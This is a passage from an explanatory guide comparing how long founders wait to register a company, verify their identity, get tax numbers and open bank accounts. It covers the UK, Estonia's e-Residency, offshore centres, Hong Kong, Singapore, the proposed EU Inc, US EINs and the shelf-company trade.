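The two directors whom the court fined in September had missed their verification deadlines and failed to file a confirmation statement on time, much like the companies on Shareflo's list. Both were real people, and both had verified their identities by the time they were convicted. Some owners may also have abandoned their companies because they felt a defunct business wasn't worth the trouble.

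Shareflo's count is better used as a list of companies to investigate. An official could ask each of the 33,675 companies for its directors' documents and find out how many of those directors exist. Nobody has published the results of such a check, so the share of false directors is unknown.

### How much longer an honest founder waits

For someone like Hannah, with a current passport and a phone that can read it, the check probably adds minutes. She does it once, and she can do it weeks before she chooses a company name. In a February 2026 survey for Companies House, 90 percent of people who had completed the check found it easy, but the survey left out anyone who gave up. In the figure reported that November, 86 percent found it straightforward.

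Other founders have more trouble. *Has Companies House ID verification worked?*, by the accountancy firm Hillier Hopkins, mentions problems with One Login and difficulties for directors without biometric passports. The registry's annual report describes a customer on a remote Scottish island whose health made facial recognition unreliable and travel to a Post Office difficult. The customer failed the check repeatedly before an adviser guided them through it. The average wait to speak to the registry by phone rose from 1 minute 24 seconds to 3 minutes 55 seconds in the year the check began, and customer satisfaction fell from just over 80 percent to 75 percent.

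A company with several directors can't be registered until all of them have verified their identities. If Hannah verifies online at 10 a.m. on Monday and applies an hour later, she can expect a certificate by Tuesday. If she also wants her friend Owen as a director, and he has to verify at a Post Office that afternoon, his result will probably arrive on Tuesday and the certificate on Wednesday. If he brings an expired passport, the application has to wait until he finds another acceptable document, unless Hannah registers the company alone and appoints him later.

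## Registering from abroad through Estonia or an offshore centre

Hannah registered her company in the country where she lives. A founder registering from abroad has to prove who they are to an office or agent that has never met them. Estonia issues foreigners an official digital identity, and anyone who has one can register a company online. The British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Seychelles leave the identity check to licensed local agents. In all four places the registry usually finishes within days, and most of the waiting comes before the application reaches it.

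### What e-Residency is

Estonia, a member of the European Union, began offering e-Residency in 2014. An e-resident receives a chip card that works as an online identity document. They can use it from abroad to log in to Estonian government services and sign documents with a signature that is valid across the EU. The card doesn't allow its holder to enter Estonia or live there, and it doesn't change where they pay personal tax.

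Suppose Ruth and Milo want to sell waterproof kayak bags to European customers through Saltmarsh Baltic OÜ, an Estonian private limited company (OÜ), the usual form for a small business. They could register it in an afternoon if they had their cards, but getting the cards is likely to take two months or more.

### Getting the card

Milo applies to the Estonian Police and Border Guard Board, which runs the whole process. According to e-Residency, the state body that promotes the programme, the online form takes 30 to 60 minutes. He uploads a colour copy of his passport, a recent photograph and a CV, and writes a short statement of how he plans to use the card. He pays a €150 fee, which he won't get back if the police refuse him. The fee will rise to €165 on 1 January 2027, according to e-Residency (2024, updated April 2026).

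The applicant has to submit the application himself. Somebody else may pay the fee, but the police don't accept applications that law firms or service providers submit for their clients. Delaware, by contrast, lets an outsider sign the certificate.

The police then review the application, generally within 30 calendar days, though they can take longer. According to e-Residency, they check the applicant's criminal record and whether there are grounds to deny them a visa or ban them from entering the country. They may also ask about the applicant's business and public social media accounts. Unlike the British check, this one also involves deciding whether Milo should have the card, which is one reason it takes weeks instead of minutes.

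If the police approve him, the card takes another two to five weeks to reach the pickup point he chose from a list of more than 50. Estonian law requires fingerprints, so he has to collect the card in person, with the passport he used to apply. He can book an appointment only after he gets an email saying the card has arrived. If his country has no pickup point, he has to travel to one and may need a visa.

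The official estimates of the total time differ because one ends when the card is ready to collect and the other when the applicant collects it. e-Residency gives six to eight weeks from application until the card is ready, about the sum of the police review and delivery times. Its application guide says most people collect the card two to four months after applying. Applicants probably spend the extra weeks booking appointments and arranging travel, and they can take up to six months before they lose the chance to collect. Enty, a company that sells services to Estonian businesses, suggests allowing three to eight weeks. Three weeks would be possible only if the police finished in about a week and the card arrived as fast as it ever does.

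### Registering the company

While he waits, Milo can find an Estonian address for the company or a contact person, a licensed local firm that forwards official letters to the company but has no power to act for it. The e-Residency programme's own pages give different rules for when he needs a contact person. *Start a company* says that any company managed from outside Estonia must have one. The registration guide requires one only if the company uses a director's home address instead of an Estonian address. Hiring a contact person satisfies both rules, costs €200 to €400 a year and takes between a day and a week to arrange.

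Once he has the card, he logs in to the state's registration portal and enters the company's name, its main line of business, its address and its owners. The name has to differ from those of existing Estonian companies and from trademarks registered in Estonia or the EU. If the registry rejects it, he can apply again for free. All the shareholders, all the directors and the contact person's firm sign electronically. The form takes 15 minutes to an hour.

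The registration fee is €265, and the minimum share capital is one cent per shareholder. Founders who use the state portal pay by bank transfer, while some formation agents' websites also accept cards and PayPal.

The review usually takes one business day. Enty says it often takes a few hours and that the legal maximum is five working days, the same as the EU limit for human founders who use the official template. Saltmarsh Baltic would then exist but still need a bank account, and banks are often more cautious than registries about companies with foreign owners.

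In one possible timetable, the registry accounts for little of the wait. Ruth and Milo both apply for cards on Monday 2 November 2026.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Both submit their applications | Monday 2 November |
| Police approve them after 30 days | Wednesday 2 December |
| Cards arrive, five weeks later | Wednesday 6 January |
| They collect the cards at the first appointment they can both attend | Monday 18 January |
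| They file for the company that afternoon | Monday 18 January |
| The company exists | Tuesday 19 January |

They have waited eleven weeks for their identities and one day for the company. They have paid the state €565 and the contact person €200 to €400. If they want a second company in March, they can skip the eleven-week wait, because a card lasts five years and isn't tied to one business. The number of companies formed per day is therefore a poor guide to how long a new founder waits.

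Founders who don't want to wait for an e-Residency card can visit a notary in Estonia instead. They can't register online, and so need a notary, if any founder or director lacks any form of Estonian digital identity, or if the new company will be a subsidiary of a foreign one. If Ruth invested through Fennimore Holdings, as she does in Saltmarsh Kayaks, she and Milo would need a notary even if they both had cards. This route could still be quicker than e-Residency for someone who can fly to Tallinn, the capital, because an in-person identity check replaces the police background check and the main delay is getting an appointment.

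### How many apply, and who is refused

e-Residency counts more than 144,000 e-residents and more than 44,000 companies that they have founded, or about three companies for every ten people. According to e-Residency, they founded 5,556 companies in 2025, 15 percent more than in 2024. Liang (2026), in *Estonia’s e‑Residency programme sees record growth in business creation*, reported more than 4,200 for 2026 by mid-September. At that rate, the year's total would be close to 6,000.

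Far fewer people can use Estonia's e-Residency system today than have joined it. Biometric Update's *Estonia e-Residency generates €125M in 2025* reports 63,000 cards in circulation when 135,000 people had become e-residents. Most of the other cards have expired, so the difference is a poor measure of revocations.

The programme's headline statistics leave out refusals and revocations, so it is hard to judge how strict the police are. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia stopped accepting applications from Russian and Belarusian citizens. The police can also revoke a card after issuing it. If they revoked Milo's, Saltmarsh Baltic would still exist and own its stock, but he could no longer use the card to sign its filings.

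### Replacing the card with a phone

Estonia plans to let applicants send their fingerprints and a facial image from a smartphone, starting in 2027. X Infotech, a Latvian company, won the contract to build the app. The government is drafting a law that would allow the police to issue an identity without meeting the applicant. Until the new system is ready, Estonia will keep issuing cards.

The change would remove the two to five weeks of delivery, the appointment and the journey, but it would not by itself remove the police review. An applicant who now waits two to four months might wait about one. A shorter wait than that would require a faster background check.

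Estonia has a financial reason to speed up e-residency. Biometric Update reports that e-residents and their companies brought the state €124.9 million in 2025, and that the government expects remote checks to add €3 million to €9 million in tax each year. Liina Vahtras, the programme's head, calls the slow process around the plastic card the biggest obstacle to its growth. The 2025 figure may make the programme look stronger than it is. Estonian World's *Estonia’s e-residency posts record revenues* argues that much of the gain came from a few sources and from the timing of tax payments.

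Silver Tambur, the co-founder of Estonian World, objects to the plan on security grounds. He thinks the card was a nuisance but that collecting it gave the state good evidence of who the holder was, and that a phone system will be only as good as its protection against fraud. The objection seems sound as far as it goes. An official who takes fingerprints at an embassy knows they come from the person at the desk, whereas an app has to detect a fake face or a copied print without an official present. The app isn't in use yet, so its failure rate is unknown.

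### Registering offshore

An offshore centre is a place that registers many companies for people who live and do business elsewhere. Examples include the British Virgin Islands (BVI) and the Cayman Islands, which are British territories in the Caribbean, and Seychelles, an independent country in the Indian Ocean. Investment funds, joint ventures and family holding companies use these centres lawfully, often because taxes are low and lenders know the company law.

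Milo couldn't normally file in any of the three himself. He would hire a licensed local firm to prepare the papers and submit them to the registry. Unlike a Delaware registered agent, an offshore agent has to carry out customer due diligence, because anti-money-laundering law applies to it much as it does to a bank, and its regulator can fine it or withdraw its licence.

The agent usually asks for a certified copy of each owner's and director's passport, recent proof of their home address, a description of the business, and an explanation of where the money comes from. If Ruth invested through Fennimore Holdings, the agent would also want that company's papers and would trace its ownership to a human being. It would also check the names against sanctions lists.

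Forming a company through an agent commonly takes one to several working days for a single owner with the documents ready. It can take weeks if the ownership runs through several companies, a document needs a notary's stamp, or an owner holds political office. An agent that already knows the customer can be much quicker, so lawyers who regularly form companies may get one in a day when a first-time client could not. These times are typical, not guaranteed, and agents who compete on speed tend to quote the best case.

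The registries process the application once the agent is satisfied. The figures below are approximate and date from 2025, so anyone relying on them should check the current fee schedules.

| Place | Registry's usual time | Registry's fee for a small company |
|---|---|---|
| British Virgin Islands | One or two working days | About $550 |
| Cayman Islands | Three to five working days, or about one for an extra charge | Over $700 |
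| Seychelles | One or two working days | $100 to $200 |

The agent also charges a fee, which is often larger than the registry's. The first year of a BVI company, including the agent and registered office, commonly costs more than $1,000, and Cayman companies tend to cost more.

### Reporting owners offshore

The three places have tightened their rules on beneficial owners since 2020, mostly under pressure from the United Kingdom, the EU and international bodies that set anti-money-laundering standards.

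Under a change to BVI company law that took effect on 2 January 2025, a new company has 30 days after incorporation to file its list of shareholders and the details of its beneficial owners with the registry. The threshold for a beneficial owner is 10 percent, compared with 25 percent in Britain. The government extended the deadline for older companies from July 2025 to 1 January 2026.

Cayman's Beneficial Ownership Transparency Act took effect in July 2024, and the authorities began enforcing it in January 2025. A company has to identify anyone with a stake of at least 25 percent, and its local service provider keeps the record and sends it to the government. Seychelles passed its Beneficial Ownership Act in 2020. Agents there keep a register for each company and enter the details in the financial intelligence unit's database.

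Unlike in Britain, the public can't search these records freely. The main users are police, tax authorities and regulators, although since 2025 Cayman has also given access to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating financial crime.

None of these duties adds much to the wait, because the agent has to collect the same information before filing anything. As in Britain, a BVI company can exist before its owner's deadline, but the BVI agent should already know who the owner is.

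Agents have not always known who owns the companies they set up. In 2016, millions of files leaked from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up companies in many offshore centres, and became known as the Panama Papers. Journalists who examined them reported that a 2015 internal audit found that the firm knew the real owners of only 204 of its 14,086 active Seychelles companies. The BVI's regulator fined the firm's local branch $440,000 later in 2016.

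The audit predates the present laws, and one notorious firm isn't a fair sample of all agents, but the audit does show how the system can fail. A registry that relies on agents receives an application that looks the same whether the agent checked carefully or not at all, and the careless agent is faster. If an agent quotes a very short time, it's therefore worth asking which checks it completes before filing.

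### Hong Kong and Singapore

Many companies registered in Hong Kong and Singapore have staff, offices and customers there, so the two cities aren't offshore centres in the same sense. They are useful comparisons because computers do much of the work at their registries.

Hong Kong's Companies Registry normally issues a certificate within an hour of an online application, while a paper application takes about four working days. The online fee in 2025 was HK$1,545, or roughly US$200. The same application registers the business with the tax authority, for about HK$2,200 a year, and the company receives both registrations together.

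Singapore can be faster still. After the founder pays S$15 for the name and S$300 for the registration, at 2025 prices, the system usually approves the company within minutes. If another government agency must approve the name or the business activity, the wait can be from 14 days to two months. A proposed school or a company with "bank" in its name may need this extra approval, much as a restricted name does in Wyoming.

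A founder abroad rarely gets the company that quickly. Singapore's filing system relies on a national login that most foreigners don't have, so they must go through a registered corporate service provider. The company also needs at least one director who lives in Singapore. Hong Kong doesn't require a local director, but it does require a local company secretary, and most foreign founders hire a licensed firm to fill that role and file the papers.

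In both cities the firm has to check its customer before it acts, as an agent in the BVI does. Ruth and Milo might spend a week satisfying a Singapore firm's checks, and the government might then approve their company in ten minutes. A resident with a national login can skip most of that week. The published registration times are accurate for the registry's part of the work, but they match a local founder's experience much better than a foreign founder's.

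### The plan for an EU-wide company

On 18 March 2026 the European Commission proposed EU Inc, an optional new kind of company that would follow one set of rules in all 27 member states. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes single corporate structure to cut red tape for businesses* reports that founders could register within 48 hours for less than €100, with no minimum capital. They would submit their information once, through a website linking the national registries, to register the company and get its tax and VAT numbers. Getting the tax number this way could matter more than the 48-hour registration, because a company isn't usable without one.

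The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must both agree to the plan. The Council adopted its position on 23 October 2026. According to *EU Inc* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, the governments kept the €100 ceiling and the 48-hour limit but stopped counting weekends and public holidays towards the 48 hours. Under that version, a registry that received an application at 10 a.m. on a Friday would have until 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

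The governments also added exceptions. Founders who didn't qualify for the fast procedure would use a slower standard one. Authorities could "stop the clock" while they looked into a problem, and could delay or refuse registration if they suspected money laundering, terrorist financing or other crimes. The 48-hour limit would therefore not protect a founder whom the authorities wanted to examine. That seems a sensible way to combine a deadline with a check, although a registry might also stop the clock just because it was short of staff.

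The Parliament hasn't agreed on a position, and talks with the Council can't start until it does. Antena 3's Romanian report *Planul perfect al Comisiei pentru start-upuri se destramă* says the legal affairs committee had twice failed to find a majority by October. mitk.am's Armenian report *EU Inc-ը կարող է բաց թողնել 2026 թվականի վերջնաժամկետը* (2026) describes a third failure on 11 November. Two right-wing groups rejected a compromise from René Repasi, the centre-left member in charge of the proposal, and the committee postponed its vote without setting a new date. Repasi said the EU had clearly missed its target of finishing in 2026.

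The dispute is mainly about workers' rights, not speed. Trade unions fear that companies would register in countries with weak rules on employee representation and operate elsewhere. Some founders who campaigned for EU Inc complain that months of bargaining are stripping the reform of its substance.

The Council wants 21 months between the law's entry into force and its first use, so even a law that entered into force on 1 January 2027 would not apply until October 2028. With the Parliament still divided, 2029 looks more likely. Until then, a foreigner who wants a company in the EU has to use one of the national systems, such as Estonia's.

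### Proving identity and registering, place by place

The times below are for a founder who lives abroad and has no local identity document. The agents' times are typical for 2025 and assume that the founder answers questions promptly.

| Place | Who checks the founder | Time to prove identity | Time to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, with e-Residency | Police, then staff at the pickup point | Six to eight weeks until the card is ready; most people collect it after two to four months | Usually one business day |
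| British Virgin Islands | Licensed agent | One working day to several weeks | One or two working days |
| Cayman Islands | Licensed service provider | One working day to several weeks | Three to five working days, or about one if expedited |
| Seychelles | Licensed agent | One working day to several weeks | One or two working days |
| Hong Kong | Usually a licensed service provider | One working day to several weeks | About an hour online, or four working days on paper |
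| Singapore | Registered service provider | One working day to several weeks | Minutes, or 14 days to two months if another agency must approve |
| EU Inc (proposed) | National authorities | Not settled | 48 hours, excluding weekends and holidays, unless an authority stops the clock |

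## From registration to a bank account

Saltmarsh Storage in Delaware, Hannah's company in Whitstable and Saltmarsh Baltic in Estonia could each exist about a day after the registry received a complete application, though in Delaware that speed costs an extra $50. None of them could deposit a customer's payment until it had a tax number and a bank account.

### Getting an EIN

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, issues employer identification numbers (EINs) for free. According to the IRS's *Employer identification number*, founders should register the company with the state first and can use the EIN to open a bank account as soon as they have it.

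Milo can get an EIN online in minutes, because his business is in the United States and he has a Social Security number (SSN). An Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the IRS gives to people who can't get an SSN, would also work. The IRS issued more than 8.2 million EINs in fiscal year 2024, 87 percent of them online, according to *Further Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen the Controls* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

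The online application can still go wrong. *When Taxpayers Struggle to Obtain an EIN, Everyone Loses* (2025), from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, describes sessions that time out after 15 minutes of inactivity and error codes that stop an application even when the applicant's records are correct. Banks often want to see the letter confirming the EIN. If Milo closes the page without downloading the letter, he has to wait a month to request a replacement.

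The times below combine the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025), which cover the application form, with its *Processing status for tax forms* as of the start of December 2026.

| Route | Who can use it | Time the IRS gives |
|---|---|---|
| Online | US-based businesses whose named person has an SSN or ITIN | Minutes |
| Phone | Companies formed abroad, with no US office | During the call |
| Fax | Anyone | 5 business days after receipt |
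| Mail | Anyone | Up to 30 days after receipt |

Suppose Inés, who lives in Uruguay and has neither an SSN nor an ITIN, forms a Wyoming LLC to sell river trips to American tourists. She can't apply for an EIN online. She can't apply by phone either, although the public instructions seem to allow it because her business has no office in the United States. The IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2026), a March change to the staff manual, classifies an LLC formed in the United States as domestic even if its address and owner are foreign, and requires staff on the international line to tell the caller to apply another way. Inés has to use fax or mail, though a Uruguayan company could get its EIN in one phone call.

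Estimates of her wait vary a lot. Stripe is a payments company that also forms companies through a service called Atlas. Its *How to get an EIN or a TIN* estimates 5 to 15 business days by fax and four to six weeks by mail for a foreign applicant. Its *How to start your business* estimates 10 to 25 business days for an Atlas customer without an SSN or ITIN. In September 2025, the Taxpayer Advocate Service reported backlogs and a wait of four weeks or more.

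The IRS figure of five business days seems to apply to a correct form that raises no questions. A more cautious estimate for a faxed application is one to five weeks. If Inés sends an illegible page or leaves out a required entry, the IRS writes back and she has to apply again. If she forgets to give a return fax number, the confirmation takes about two weeks to reach her by post.

### The responsible party

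Every applicant has to name a "responsible party", the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Unless the applicant is a government body, that party must be a human being, so Ruth couldn't name Fennimore Holdings. If more than one person qualifies, the company chooses which of them to name, so she and Milo could name only him.

Many American companies first have to tell a government which human is in charge when they apply for an EIN, the federal tax number. The IRS doesn't allow nominees to apply, and a company must report a new responsible party within 60 days. Somebody like Inés, who has no SSN and can't get an ITIN, writes "foreign" or "N/A" in place of the number, so the IRS has no American tax number to check her name against.

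The check on Americans is also weak. The online system compares the name with the SSN, but the IRS rates it at the lowest of three levels of identity assurance, which doesn't require linking the applicant to a specific real person. A match therefore doesn't prove that the applicant is the person named. Some people have told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that they received EINs they never requested. TIGTA recommended moving to the second level, which requires evidence that the claimed identity exists. The IRS agreed to do so if its yearly evaluation supports the change.

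The IRS also limits each responsible party to one EIN a day. TIGTA found 8,206 EINs that broke this limit between December 2020 and December 2023, a tiny share of the roughly 24 million issued over about the same period. More worryingly, it found that applicants had used nine SSNs to get 10,271 EINs over six years, an average of about 1,140 each. A person who applied every business day for six years could get about 1,500 without breaking the rule. The limit slows down anyone who wants many companies at once, but it does little to stop a patient applicant.

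The IRS told the auditors that it would raise the limit to ten a day in October 2025. The increase doesn't seem to have happened, because its *IRM Procedural Update* (2026) from July still has staff refuse a second application on the same business day.

### Tax registration in the United Kingdom

Hannah doesn't have to apply for a company tax number. According to *Corporation Tax and VAT* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, the British tax authority HMRC automatically creates a Corporation Tax record within 48 hours for a company that registers with Companies House. HMRC then posts the company's taxpayer reference to it. If Hannah signs up to manage the tax online, she also has to wait for an activation code to arrive by post.

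Registering for value added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect for the government, takes much longer. Hannah has to register only if her taxable sales exceed £90,000 in twelve months or she expects them to exceed that amount in the next 30 days. She could register voluntarily to reclaim the VAT on her kayaks.

HMRC aims to process 80 percent of VAT applications within 40 working days, or eight weeks. It processed 80.25 percent in that time in 2022/23, 88.08 percent in 2023/24 and 94.73 percent in 2024/25. Registration is usually faster than the target implies, because HMRC approves many applications automatically. Commercial guides suggest two to four weeks for a simple online application.

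VAT applicants should wait 40 working days before contacting HMRC, according to HMRC's *Who should register for VAT*. The magazine *Tax Adviser* reported that HMRC had moved to this figure in two related notices in May 2024, up from 15 working days for group registration and 30 for cancelling a registration.

Refusals of VAT registration are common. Tomlinson (2026), in *VAT*, gave Parliament figures for applications from companies less than two years old, from August 2022 to 1 January 2026. HMRC accepted about 328,000 automatically and 158,200 (about 28 percent) after a review, and refused 88,300 (about 15 percent). The refusal figure covers every reason, so it includes honest founders who filled in the form badly as well as fraudsters.

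Hannah can trade through Saltmarsh Whitstable while she waits for its VAT number, although she can't show VAT on an invoice until she has it. She has to give HMRC the company's bank details when she applies online, so she would normally open the account first.

### How a bank takes on a company

A bank doing customer due diligence usually asks for the certificate, the tax number, identity documents, a description of the business, and an estimate of the payments in and out. It may also ask for a lease, a supplier's contract, or proof of where the first deposit came from.

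American banks must identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company opening an account, and one person who controls it. Banks still have this duty even though FinCEN has stopped collecting owners' names from American companies. When Ruth and Milo open an account for Saltmarsh Kayaks, the bank has to identify Ruth as the person behind Fennimore Holdings. British law uses a similar threshold, and a British bank can't rely only on the Companies House register to confirm who the owners are. The bank will still do its own check on Hannah, even though she has a verification code.

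Software usually makes the first decision. It compares names and addresses with official records and sanctions lists, tests the identity documents, and scores the business for risk. It passes the application to a member of staff if something doesn't match or the score is high. Common reasons include:

- owners who live abroad or hold their shares through other companies
- a business that handles a lot of cash, cryptocurrency or other people's money
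- an address that many unrelated companies share
- an owner who holds political office or has a name similar to one on a sanctions list
- expected payments that look too large for a new business

None of these proves that anything is wrong. Inés would meet the first, and perhaps the third because her agent's Wyoming address may serve thousands of companies. A reviewer would probably ask for more documents, and every reply would put her back in a queue. If the bank refuses her, it may not tell her why, since the law often forbids banks to reveal a suspicion of money laundering.

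There is much less official evidence on these checks than on registries. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, makes larger providers publish how long they take to open business accounts. Those figures cover only successful applications, so they don't include how long refused founders waited. American regulators don't publish a refusal rate for business accounts.

Hong Kong has published some of the few official rates at which banks refuse to open business accounts. After complaints from small companies, its banking regulator reported that banks had turned down around 10 percent of applications in early 2016 and about 4 percent by 2018. The figures are old, and they may leave out founders who gave up before the bank decided.

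A company can lose its bank account after opening it. Major British banks closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, about 2.7 percent of the total, according to figures Parliament's Treasury Committee published in 2024. Some of those companies were inactive, so the figure doesn't measure suspected crime, but it does mean that checks continue after an account opens.

### Online firms that serve start-ups

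Several firms offer to shorten the wait by combining registration, the EIN and a bank account. No independent body has tested the times they claim.

According to Rho, a rival, Atlas costs $500, including Delaware's filing fees, expedited processing and a registered agent for the first year. Stripe says that incorporation typically takes one or two business days, and that an Atlas company can then take US card payments before it has an EIN. According to Stripe's *Payments and banking before receiving your EIN*, the company can also open a Stripe account that holds money and transfer its balance to an outside bank.

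If those claims are accurate, a Delaware company could take money two days after its founder applied, even if the founder was a foreigner who would wait weeks for an EIN. Without that tax number, the company wouldn't yet be usable as this reference defines the term, but its customers might not notice. The payment firm would still have to check who was behind it. Inés couldn't use this route for her LLC, since Atlas forms companies only in Delaware.

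*Can I open a business account without an EIN*, by the financial technology firm Meow, says a founder can start an account application with the firm while the EIN is pending and upload the IRS application paperwork as a placeholder. American law lets a bank open an account for a company that has applied for its EIN, provided the bank confirms the application and gets the number within a reasonable time. Many banks prefer to wait for the number.

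| Firm | What it claims | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe Atlas | Incorporation in 1 to 2 business days, then US card payments and a Stripe account before the EIN | How often Stripe refuses a founder or holds payments for review |
| Meow | A founder can apply for an account with the EIN pending | How long approval takes, and for whom |

Rho offers business accounts itself, so its criticism of Atlas isn't neutral. The most useful figure in its comparison is probably the 10 to 35 business days it attributes to Stripe for getting an EIN without an SSN, because the upper end is two weeks longer than the 25 days in Stripe's own guide.

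### What international comparisons measure

*The Regulation of Entry*, a 2002 paper by Simeon Djankov, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, compared these waits across 85 countries before most registries were online. The official steps required of a new firm took two business days in Canada and 152 in Madagascar, with an average of about 47. The times exclude any delay caused by the founder or the officials.

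The World Bank's Doing Business series grew out of this work. Its last edition, *Doing Business 2020*, put the time to start a business at 4.2 days in the United States, 4.5 in the United Kingdom, 3.5 in Estonia, half a day in New Zealand and 230 days in Venezuela.

The Bank ended the series in 2021 because of data irregularities, which didn't involve the American, British or Estonian figures. But those figures are of limited use here because the Bank assumed a company with only domestic owners, and its American figure came from New York and Los Angeles, not Delaware. The Estonian figure of 3.5 days therefore applied to an Estonian who already had a digital identity, while a new e-resident might still be waiting for police approval after a month.

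Business Ready's separate times for domestic and foreign firms solve only part of this problem. A foreign founder may also wait longer for a tax number and a bank review, so the gap between domestic and foreign founders in the time it takes to get a usable company could be wider than the gap at the registry.

Legal times can also be a poor guide to what firms experience. In 2015 the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the legal times in Doing Business for construction permits, operating licences and imports with the waits that company managers reported in World Bank surveys. The legal times were poor predictors of the managers' answers, and firms in the same country reported very different waits. They argued that, where the state is weak, strict rules become the starting point for individual deals with officials.

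Company registration wasn't one of their three measures, and an automated registry leaves much less room for a deal than a building inspector does. Their finding probably applies better to banks. One founder may wait a day for an account while another with an identical certificate waits a month, depending on where they live and what they sell, so an average would describe neither wait well.

### Four founders

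The timetable below starts at 10 a.m. on a Monday, in a period without public holidays. Each founder has chosen a name and, where necessary, hired an agent. Milo pays for Delaware's 24-hour service. Inés uses Wyoming's online filing and faxes the IRS that morning. Hannah verifies her identity and applies to Companies House the same day. Milo's friend Tomas, the fourth founder, has just applied for Estonian e-Residency.

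Opening the bank account is the least certain step. The timetable assumes one working day if software approves the application and four weeks if a person reviews it, but neither figure is a measured average. A faster provider could decide within minutes, and a difficult review could take longer than four weeks.

| Founder | Steps in order | If all goes well | In a slower case | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
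| Milo, Delaware | Registry, 1 day; EIN, minutes; account, 1 day to 4 weeks | 2 days | 29 days | The account, if a person reviews it |
| Inés, Wyoming LLC | Registry, minutes; EIN, 1 to 5 weeks; account, 1 day to 4 weeks | 8 days | 63 days | The EIN |
| Hannah, United Kingdom | Identity and registry, 1 day; then tax reference, about a week, alongside account, 1 day to 4 weeks | 8 days | 29 days | The posted tax reference, or the account if a person reviews it |
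| Tomas, Estonia | Card, 6 to 17 weeks; registry, 1 day; account, 1 day to 4 weeks | 44 days | 148 days | The card |

Hannah can wait for her tax reference and her bank account at the same time, so the total wait is the longer of the two. HMRC should have a record of her company by Thursday, and a letter with the reference, posted that day, might arrive the following Tuesday. If her bank approves her on Wednesday, she can accept payments almost a week before she has the reference. If the bank takes four weeks, waiting for the letter adds no time.

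Inés could save time in the same way. In her slower case, she waits five weeks for the EIN and then four for the account, or nine in all. If a provider reviewed her application while the EIN was pending, the two waits would overlap, and she could have a usable company after about five weeks.

Without the $50 surcharge, Milo could wait two to five weeks for his certificate, and registration would probably become his slowest step. He can't make up the time by applying for the EIN early, because the IRS wants the company to exist first.

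Tomas can arrange a contact person while the police review his application, so this adds no time. He probably can't open the company's account until the company exists. Traditional Estonian banks often want evidence of a real connection with the country, so many e-residents use payment firms elsewhere in Europe instead.

If they each formed a second company, Tomas's slowest step would be opening the bank account. Inés would have to fax the IRS again for a new EIN.

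## Buying a ready-made shelf company

Tomas expects to wait at least six weeks for his Estonian card. A German seller offers him a shelf company that he could own this week. It has a registration number and €25,000 in the bank, and it has never had a customer.

### Why sellers keep companies in stock

The trade in shelf companies developed because registries were slow. People buying a building or a business sometimes had to sign before a registry could create a company to sign for them. Law firms and corporate service providers therefore formed a few companies in advance and kept them ready to sell.

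Buying a shelf company still makes sense in Germany. A GmbH, the usual limited liability company there, takes four to eight weeks on average to set up, according to DigitalService, the German government's software unit. EU rules allow a registry at most ten working days for an online formation, so much of that wait probably comes before the registry has a complete application.

There is less reason to buy a shelf company in Britain. HM Treasury's *MLRs Consultation Response* (July 2025) says service providers use fewer shelf companies than before because customers can now form a company more easily and cheaply themselves. The advantage of buying can also shrink within a year or so, as it did in Delaware after the backlog of early 2022.

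Other buyers want an old registration date, which they hope will impress a lender or a customer. They usually pay more, and the benefit is less certain.

### How a sale works

If Hannah had bought her British company, she would have started with a seller's list of names and registration dates. Say she picks Brackwell 112 Ltd. The seller signs a transfer of the shares to her. The seller's employee, who has been the only director, appoints Hannah and then resigns, so the company always has a director. Hannah moves the registered office to Whitstable and passes a resolution to change the name. The new name takes effect when Companies House issues a certificate showing it.

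Hannah would also have to tell Companies House about the change of directors and owners, and she would have three months from the start of trading to tell HMRC that the company is active. A founder gives most of these details in one application, so she would file more forms as a buyer. She would still need her identity code, because Companies House asks for it when an existing company appoints a director.

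Until the summer of 2026, a British seller of shelf companies did not have to find out who the buyer was. A service provider had to carry out customer due diligence when it formed a company for a customer. If it formed one for stock, there was no customer to check, and the later sale wasn't a regulated service. In the Treasury's consultation, 95 percent of respondents supported closing this gap. *The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) closed it, and came into force on 30 June 2026, according to CILEx Regulation, a regulator of legal professionals. Each sale now counts as a business relationship, so the seller has to check the buyer whatever the company's price.

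Selling an American company involves less paperwork with the state. The seller transfers the shares or LLC membership in a private document, and neither Delaware nor Wyoming requires a filing about the new owner. If the company already has an EIN, the buyer has to report the new responsible party to the IRS.

After a shelf company is sold, its founding document still shows the name of whoever signed it. Wholesale Shelf Corporations, an American seller, recommends amending it to show the buyer's name, because banks and lenders sometimes ask for that. The firm charges $250 for the amendment, plus a state fee, usually $25 to $250.

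Wholesale Shelf Corporations also advertises its companies as "ready to operate immediately". But under its conditions, a buyer from a different state than the company's must register the company in their home state before it can open a bank account or borrow there. If Milo bought a Wyoming company to save time, he would still have to wait in the Delaware queue.

### What sellers charge

Nearly all published prices come from sellers or from people promoting them, and some are old. In 2011 Reuters described Wyoming Corporate Services, which had more than 700 companies for sale from a small house near the state capitol in Cheyenne. Clevver, an online provider of companies and business addresses, had a price list online in April 2024 that gave the year each company was formed.

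More recent German prices are for companies that have never traded. IamExpat's *Start your German business in just 5 days with GmbH Tax Services* is an article promoting a seller. The guide *Buy a Shelf Company in Germany (Vorratsgesellschaft)* (2026) is unsigned, so its price is only a rough check on the seller's. FORIS, a German firm that says it has founded more than 12,000 companies, advertises a monthly package. The formation agent Uniwide sells offshore companies that already have a nominee director and shareholder.

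| Source of the price | Company | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 2011, on Wyoming Corporate Services | A few months old | $645 |
| Reuters, 2011, on Wyoming Corporate Services | Six years old | $5,995 |
| Clevver | German company formed in 2021 | $4,900 |
| Clevver | German UG (a small GmbH, with capital from €1) formed in 2020 | $3,500 |
| Clevver | GmbH formed in 2019 | $5,900 |
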